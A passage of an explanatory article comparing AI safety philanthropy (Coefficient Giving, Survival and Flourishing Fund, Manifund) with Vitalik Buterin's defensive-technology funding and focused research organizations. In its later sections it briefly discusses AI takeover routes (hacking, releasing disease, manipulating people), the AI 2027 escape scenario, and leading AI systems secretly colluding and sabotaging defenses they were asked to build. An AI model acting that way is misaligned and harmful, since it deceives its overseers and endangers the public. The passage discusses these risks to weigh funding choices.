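The 2020 memo recommended that a single program manager select FROs, because review committees tend to reject ideas their members disagree on. Convergent works similarly. It surveys scientists, maps missing tools, looks for founders and donors, and then helps run the projects it chooses. Marblestone and Gamick knew of no other organization dedicated to creating FROs.

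They estimate that 100 to 200 missing tools would suit the model. Convergent has launched 12 organizations, leaving about nine in ten of those gaps open. The tastes of a few people and their donors strongly influence which ones it fills, and a project also has to interest someone able to give tens of millions of dollars. Brain mapping, where the founders began, has done well, with both E11 Bio and Meridial working on it.

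Convergent Research reduces this problem by publishing its map of gaps, which lets another funder fund work on a neglected one. In November 2026 it announced in *A mission control for frontier technology* that Marblestone would step down as chief executive on December 1 and become an adviser.

### What would have happened without the FROs

Lean was already succeeding before it had an FRO. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged its users to check a proof he half doubted, and they did. In 2021 the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon $20 million for a center devoted to Lean. AI companies then found they needed a proof checker, and some might have paid to improve Lean.

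Lean can be roughly compared with Rocq (formerly Coq), an older rival. De Moura reports that in 2025 Lean was the only proof assistant with a respectable place in one ranking of programming languages, while Rocq was at the very bottom. The FRO may have contributed to Lean's lead, but Lean also had a much larger effort to formalize mathematics, which attracted AI companies, so the ranking can't isolate the FRO's effect.

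Convergent could get better evidence of whether the FRO model is needed by following the teams it turns down. Three of the five teams in the British residency were not in the April 2026 launch. If they build their tools anyway, at a university or in a company, the model was less necessary than its founders believe. Three teams are too few to settle the question, but Convergent could also follow the other applicants, since it already has nearly 100 names.

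## How this money compares with mainstream AI safety philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, also provides some of the money for focused research organizations. It expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about two and a half times what Owocki thinks Balvi and Kanro have given away since 2022. Coefficient spends most of this on research into AI systems and on the people who do it, while Buterin's funds have paid mainly for medical research, air sensors and vaccines. AI safety funders and d/acc's backers disagree about how soon very powerful AI will arrive and whom to trust with it.

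### What to count

Mainstream AI safety philanthropy consists of grants meant to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Coefficient makes such grants but also funds many other causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, so its total budget is a poor guide to its AI safety spending. Coefficient's CEO, Berger (2026), reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. It expects to direct that much to AI safety alone in 2026.

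Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives separate figures for the two budgets that matter here:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

Coefficient's AI and biosecurity budgets have both grown at least fivefold in two years, so it has not funded its AI work by cutting biosecurity. Biosecurity has stayed at roughly 13 to 16 percent of the combined total. In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025.

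*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of funders, puts Coefficient's AI safety grants for 2025 at $400 million. That total comes from published grants by two Coefficient funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own figure covers technical research, security and efforts to bring people into the field, and may leave out policy work.

The directory's estimates for all the funders add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice because some funders give through others, but that could hardly explain the threefold rise.

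### The budgets side by side

| Funder | Latest yearly sum | Typical grant | Main fields | Instruments | Openness rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, AI safety | $351 million (2025) | $1.8 million on average | Alignment, security, training researchers | Grants | Not stated |
| Coefficient, biosecurity | Over $150 million (2026 so far) | About $400,000 | Policy, detection, drugs, clean air | Grants | Not stated |
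| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million (2025) | $390,000 on average | Existential risk from AI | Grants | Not stated |
| Future of Life Institute | $26.7 million (2025) | Not stated | Keeping AI beneficial | Grants, its own campaigns | Not stated |
| Manifund | $6 million (2025) | $26,000 on average | AI safety | Grants, many chosen by individuals | Publishes its grants |
| Balvi and Kanro | $50–100 million on average | $250,000 to $50 million | Pandemics, long Covid, medical devices | Gifts, some investment | As open as is viable |
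| Entrepreneurs First, def/acc | Not disclosed | $250,000 | Security, military defense | Shares and a SAFE | None in its terms |
| Foresight Institute | About $3 million (2026 plan) | $30,000–$100,000 | AI safety, brains, nanotechnology, longevity | Grants, offices, computing | Open source |
| Convergent Research | $72.4 million in revenue (2024) | $20–50 million per organization | Scientific tools | Multi-year nonprofits | Release or license inventions |

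The sums are not strictly comparable. Coefficient's figure is money promised, some of which it will pay over several years, while Convergent's is income, including gifts from Coefficient. The lower figure for Balvi and Kanro is the $200 million in announced transfers averaged over four years, and the higher one is Owocki's unaudited total averaged over the same period. Edge City is missing because it does not seem to have published accounts.

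Even the higher figure for Buterin's funds is less than a third of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. But it exceeds Coefficient's biosecurity budget for that year, so Buterin may have been the larger donor to defenses against disease until 2026.

Grant sizes overlap between the two groups. Coefficient recently approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress. Each grant is about the size of a large FRO's budget. At the other extreme, Manifund's grants are smaller than Foresight's.

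The openness rules differ more. Balvi, Kanro and Foresight require grantees to share what they make, but Balvi and Kanro don't publish full lists of their own grants. Manifund makes its grants public, but this doesn't oblige grantees to publish their research.

### The $160 million grant

Coefficient's $160 million award to Resolution is its largest AI safety grant, according to both Manifund (2026) and Coefficient itself. Berger described it slightly more narrowly as the biggest for "AI technical safety", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution is a nonprofit that started in June 2026 under the researcher Geoffrey Irving. It aims to make alignment research more rigorous by combining mathematical theory with experiments, and to have AI do much of the work.

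Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that only $108 million is certain. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. The $108 million is more than twice the reported size of Balvi's grant to Openwater.

Coefficient confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. It approved another grant in 12 days, giving $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute for mathematicians interested in AI safety. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from the employee who investigated it and one other person. Buterin's funds used to stand out for giving quickly to unproven teams, but large foundations can now do the same.

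Manifund cites the Resolution grant as evidence in favor of much smaller grants. It gives budgets to "regrantors", individuals who choose where the money goes. In August 2023 four of them together gave $143,000 to a new research group, Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that if the gift had bought shares, the stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting.

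This shows that the regrantors spotted a team that a large funder later wanted to fund, but not that the research made AI safer, because the "price" in the calculation reflects another donor's opinion.

Manifund also argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few good opportunities that others miss. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. The same reasoning supports Foresight's small grants.

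### Shared interests and grantees

Open Philanthropy was supporting research on clean air before it changed its name to Coefficient. In November 2022 it gave $60,000 for a meeting of experts on far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that may kill germs without harming people in the room. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Far-UVC Event (2023)* (2023) describes a $165,000 grant for a larger meeting the next year, where several dozen experts would draw up a plan for research on whether far-UVC can safely reduce the spread of disease indoors. Balvi had announced money for ordinary ultraviolet lamps in May 2022, so both funders became interested in ultraviolet light at about the same time, well before Buterin coined the name d/acc.

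Open Philanthropy later gave the University of Pretoria about $755,000 to study far-UVC. With the two meetings, that comes to just under $1 million, compared with Buterin's $24.4 million for San Diego and Maryland.

The far-UVC study is one of 24 biosecurity grants, worth $32.1 million in total, that Open Philanthropy listed together and made from about 2023 to 2025. Judging by the grants' titles, about $18 million went to policy groups, fellowships and meetings, and about $8.5 million to detecting pathogens, developing antiviral drugs and studying far-UVC. Most of the rest was general support. Coefficient's biosecurity money has therefore gone largely to people who advise governments, while Buterin's has gone to laboratories, patients' groups and companies. Both kinds of funding may be needed, since a school will rarely install an air cleaner without official guidance and a device that works.

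Several organizations have received money from both groups:

- Good Ventures, Coefficient's largest funding partner, led an equity investment in PopVax, which also has grants from Balvi.
- Open Philanthropy gave Convergent Research $400,000 for biosecurity projects.
- Manifund's regrantors gave Apollo Research $335,000 in 2023, after Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided $2 million.
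- The Future of Life Institute has recommended a grant to Foresight's Existential Hope program.

Foresight may also forward applications to Lightcone Commons, a new grant program that plans to give about $20 million in 2026. Its first donors include Jaan Tallinn, who provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, who does the same for Good Ventures. A founder working on defensive AI security could therefore apply to Foresight and receive money from mainstream AI safety donors.

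### What became of the Future of Life Institute's coins

Buterin donated to mainstream AI safety before he wrote about d/acc. *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to Donate* lists a May 2021 gift of 1,050 ether to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. That was worth about $4 million at the price implied by his $50 million gift to GiveWell. The Shiba Inu coins he sent to the Future of Life Institute turned out to be worth far more.

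Vitalik Buterin had expected the Future of Life Institute to raise $10 million to $25 million from the coins he gave it. But CoinDesk (2026) reported that the institute was spending "hundreds of millions of dollars", in ways that made him uncomfortable. That amount is plausible, since CryptoRelief got $463 million for the coins he gave it.

Buterin objected that the institute had moved away from the approach he supported when he donated. He had raised his concerns with the institute several times before making them public in March 2026. He also praised some of its recent work, including research on how to keep AI from concentrating power and a "pro-human AI declaration" that drew support from conservatives, progressives and libertarians in several parts of the world.

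The institute's recent spending helps explain his unease. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, of which $26.7 million went to other charities. Its next largest expense was marketing and communications, at $5.8 million, more than it spent on payroll. An organization would spend its money this way to change public opinion and policy, but probably not to develop defensive technology.

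Almost all of the institute's income that year, $45.2 million, came from the Lightcone Foundation, a separate organization whose board includes the institute's executive director. The foundation's own funding sources are not listed in the accounts, so the share of the 2025 spending that came from Buterin's coins cannot be determined from them.

Buterin had no say over this money once he had given it away, unlike the part of his other gift that CryptoRelief returned to him. He had to rely on the judgment of the institute's leaders, much as people must rely on the leaders of an AI company. The outcome may have reinforced his preference for safeguards that don't depend on anyone's judgment.

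### Resilience money from companies and governments

Among new funders, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, comes closest to matching d/acc's priorities. Its "AI resilience" program, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The foundation has granted $130 million so far and plans to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* guesses that about $250 million of that $1 billion will go to AI safety, but does not estimate how much will pay for defensive technology.

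Even a quarter of that sum would be more than $60 million for biosecurity and cybersecurity, close to Coefficient's biosecurity budget in 2025. But the foundation's wealth grows with OpenAI's, and OpenAI builds some of the systems that people may need defenses against. The foundation has good reasons to pay for vaccines and secure software, which don't restrict OpenAI's business. A grantee who wanted to campaign for a pause in AI development would have more reason to worry about offending the foundation.

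Staff at other AI companies may also soon become large donors. Resolution expects a great deal of money to follow when Anthropic goes public, and Manifund wants employees of AI companies to act as regrantors with some of their own money. Coefficient cites these possible donations as a reason for organizations to expand now, since they need time to hire before they can use more money well.

The British government funds alignment research through UK AISI, the AI Security Institute that Clifford helped to set up. The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and has since raised the total to £27 million and chosen its first 60 grantees. The project's backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. OpenAI added $7.5 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and PopVax's funder Renaissance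 Philanthropy administers that money.

The US government's BREATHE program does more for defensive technology in d/acc's sense. It can spend up to $156 million over five years, or about $31 million a year, which is slightly more than Coefficient spent on all biosecurity in 2024. Britain's ARIA has put £7 million into Echo Labs' ecological forecasts.

### The objection from short timelines

In January 2025, Buterin summarized the objection from the AI safety community that he found most compelling. The objection is that strong defenses would be a fine plan if powerful AI were 50 years away, but AI that can do most human work may be three years away, and superintelligence another three. On this view, people can't rely only on speeding up good technology and must also slow down the dangerous kind, with regulations that powerful people may dislike.

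The sooner dangerous AI is likely to arrive, the more good a slow project must do to be a better investment than a fast one. Suppose dangerous AI has a fixed chance *h* of arriving each year, and a project is useless unless it finishes first. A project that takes *t* years then has a (1 − *h*)*ᵗ* chance of finishing in time. If *h* is 20 percent, a two-year alignment research project has a 64 percent chance, and a defense that takes eight years to develop and install has a 17 percent chance. The defense would have to do almost four times as much good to be the better investment. If *h* is 5 percent, the chances are 90 percent and 66 percent, and the defense would have to do only about 1.4 times as much good.

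The pandemic projects support the objection so far. Varro received $20 million from Kanro in October 2024 and hopes to sell its breath test by the end of 2027. Even if it succeeds, clinics would have to buy the device. Software can be deployed faster. Amazon already uses a privacy service that its engineers verified in Lean, but most software has no such proof.

Coefficient is acting on something like this calculation. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking now expects powerful AI sooner than they once did, because of progress in AI agents, AI companies' revenue and personal experience with the tools. One team works only on what to do if powerful AI arrives within a few years. Coefficient still thinks most of its work would be worth doing if it took longer.

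New funds have similar priorities. EA Funds is starting a Transformative AI Fund that will focus on technical safety and governance. It expects most of its early grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest, which is also the usual argument for Balvi's riskier projects.

### Buterin's answer

Buterin accepted part of the objection and suggested two ways to gain time. One is legal liability for the people who use, host or develop an AI system, and for those who own equipment that an AI hacks and uses to do great harm. A hospital could then be liable if an AI took over its unpatched computers to attack a power grid, so it would have a reason to buy better security.

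The other is a way to pause AI. Buterin would have governments require large-scale AI hardware to contain chips that stop working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, sign a permit every week. The permit would cover all the hardware or none, so that no country could exempt its own army. The aim would be to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

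Buterin's switch brings him closer to mainstream funders than the d/acc label suggests. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include liability laws, off-switches and controls built into AI hardware. Buterin's switch would also give three institutions enormous power over the world's computers, since any one of them could stop the machines by refusing to sign. It would still be a central control, although he would limit that power by applying it to everyone equally and exempting consumer devices.

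He considers both measures temporary. He expects tasks that take a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years, so the extra time is valuable only if people use it to build lasting defenses. An AI trying to take over might hack computers, release a disease or manipulate people. Secure software, clean air and tools like Community Notes would make each of these harder.

In July 2025 Buterin also replied to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon escapes human control. Kokotajlo, now Apollo's mission director, co-wrote it. Shib Magazine's *The Warning and the Fallout* quotes Buterin's complaint that the scenario lets the leading AI improve rapidly while everyone else's abilities stay "in roughly the same place". He argued that if AI makes attackers more capable, it should also help defenders, who might develop vaccines and repair software far faster than they do now.

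A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* argued that Buterin's plan needs many independent AI systems. In the AI 2027 scenario, the best systems are all on the same side and would design the defenses. If a vaccine or security tool stood in their way, they could fail to produce it or make a poor version. The commenter added that even hundreds of companies might not provide independent systems, because they would train their models on similar data with similar methods.

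Proof checkers such as Lean offer a partial answer for software, but biology has no equivalent. Only a trial can show whether a vaccine works, and trials take months even when AI designs the vaccine in a day.

### Many scenarios and few trusted authorities

Defenses can also be useful even if the AI safety community is wrong about AI. Clean air would reduce deaths in a natural pandemic, a terrorist attack or an ordinary flu season. Alignment research helps mainly if AI systems might pursue goals that people did not intend.

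But a defense that is useful in more situations can still be the worse investment. Suppose a natural pandemic has a 20 percent chance of killing 10 million people in the next decade, and a clean-air program would prevent a tenth of those deaths. The program would save 200,000 lives on average. Suppose AI has a 2 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and an alignment program would lower that risk to 1.98 percent. That program would save 1.6 million lives on average, eight times as many. If it lowered the risk by only a tenth as much, it would save 160,000, slightly fewer than the clean-air program.

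These figures are invented, but they show a real problem for AI safety funders. The choice depends on whether research lowers the risk by 1% or 0.1%, and nobody knows how to measure the difference. Researchers can measure how clean air affects infections, but they have not yet run the large trials that would settle the question.

Buterin also prefers defenses because they depend on fewer people in power behaving well. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he discussed trust in authority as an overlooked source of disagreement about AI. People who expect AI companies and governments to act responsibly will want to give them better research and stronger powers, while people who worry about how they might use those powers will prefer tools that ordinary people can keep.

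Buterin (2026) returned to the subject on November 28 in *Contra Scott on SURA*. The writer Scott Alexander had defended what he called "plan C", in which the more responsible AI companies build very powerful AI before their rivals and use the lead to make it safe. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalist plan to win the AI race, because in both a group that considers itself good gets the dangerous technology first. He says he has at most medium confidence in his argument.

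His preferred alternative combines public access to AI models, distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He also fears that if several companies followed plan C, they would see each other as threats and start an arms race.

This argument applies better to AI companies than to AI safety philanthropy. Resolution is an independent nonprofit, and Coefficient encourages staff at leading AI companies to leave and start their own projects. But someone inside an AI company still has to use the research done outside it. If Resolution found a reliable way to align an AI system and a company ignored it to save three months, the public would gain very little, whereas a filter in a classroom works whatever that company decides.

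### Gitcoin's criticism of d/acc

Owocki of Gitcoin supports d/acc but complains that it has little organized funding. He calls it "a banner without an army". In *The d/acc Ecosystem* (2026), he argues that nobody has mapped the whole field, checked which projects are really defensive, or built a system to direct money to the best ones.

He proposes that funders ask whether each project's product will work, whether it will stay defensive if it succeeds, and how the project will support itself. His example for the second question is a system that detects faked videos, which someone could also use to make better fakes. Mutable Tactics' drone software would need the same scrutiny. He also wants every entry on the map to include the attack it guards against and how the defense works.

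Owocki suggests a fund that mixes venture capital, donations for public goods, starting grants for projects that may later earn revenue, and larger sums for projects that are already working. This would suit a company like Varro, which needed a grant to open its designs and will need much more money to manufacture devices. He doesn't specify the fund's size or who would manage it, but his description of the ideal coordinator, with wide contacts and knowledge of funding methods, fits Gitcoin well. A single coordinator for all of d/acc would also be odd for a movement that tries to avoid central control.

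Coefficient already does much of what Owocki wants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts about 70 people working on Coefficient's AI safety grants, and they usually look for projects themselves instead of waiting for applications. Coefficient says it could give more if it had more staff. Balvi relies partly on volunteers, who may know a great deal about airborne disease but would struggle to investigate chips, drones, vaccines and voting systems as well.

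In his earlier market map, Owocki found digital defenses fairly mature and physical ones underdeveloped, and said few institutions were funding the physical ones. He overlooked Coefficient's biosecurity grants and the US government's BREATHE program, which both support physical defenses without using the d/acc name. A donor relying on a map of only self-described d/acc projects could duplicate this work.

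Owocki also thinks the Ethereum community should be the main funder, because success in d/acc would make Ethereum more valuable. That would tie the field's funding to the price of ether, which is volatile. EconoTimes reported that ether had fallen to about $1,334 on December 5, 2026, roughly a third below the average price Buterin got in February. Owocki himself warns that a defensive technology with a single funder is fragile "in exactly the way d/acc is supposed to prevent".

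Mainstream AI safety philanthropy is also vulnerable because it depends on a few donors. One donor supplied 99 percent of the Future of Life Institute's income in 2025, Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Resolution depends entirely on Coefficient for now. Coefficient is gradually reducing its reliance on the couple behind Good Ventures. Other donors provided more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed in 2025, more than twice what they provided in 2024.

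### Facts that would change the balance

Better evidence about when dangerous AI will arrive would matter most in deciding how to divide the money. If dangerous AI is likely within three years, a new vaccine company or brain-mapping project will probably finish too late, and money should go to alignment, policy and the fastest defenses, such as repairing critical software. If it is likely to take 15 years, there is time to install air-cleaning equipment in schools and hospitals, and slower projects should get a larger share.

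Donors also need to know how AI is likely to harm people. Criminals may use AI to make a disease or attack a hospital well before any AI acts on its own, and even a perfectly obedient model could make such attacks easier. Evidence that misuse is the nearer danger would favor funding biosecurity and cybersecurity. Signs that leading AI systems secretly cooperate with each other would favor funding alignment, because those systems might sabotage the defenses people asked them to build.

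Alignment research would have a stronger claim to funding if its results still held for newer models. Resolution could show this by finding a method on today's models and correctly predicting how it would perform on the next generation. If methods kept failing on newer models, another $160 million would be harder to justify, though learning why they failed could support the case for a pause.

Defensive projects need evidence from actual use. Fewer infections in buildings with virus sensors, or fewer successful attacks on verified software, would show that Buterin's approach can protect people at a reasonable cost. Funders could also help by recording how long each grantee took to get from its first grant to its first thousand users, because the argument over timelines depends on it.

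A new donor's best choice also depends on what the next million dollars would buy. Coefficient expects to keep rejecting some good proposals while it concentrates on the most important ones. A donor who can judge the rejected proposals might find excellent AI safety projects that still need money. A donor who knows more about ventilation or computer security may do more good in those fields, especially by paying to maintain tools when other funders want to pay only for their launch.
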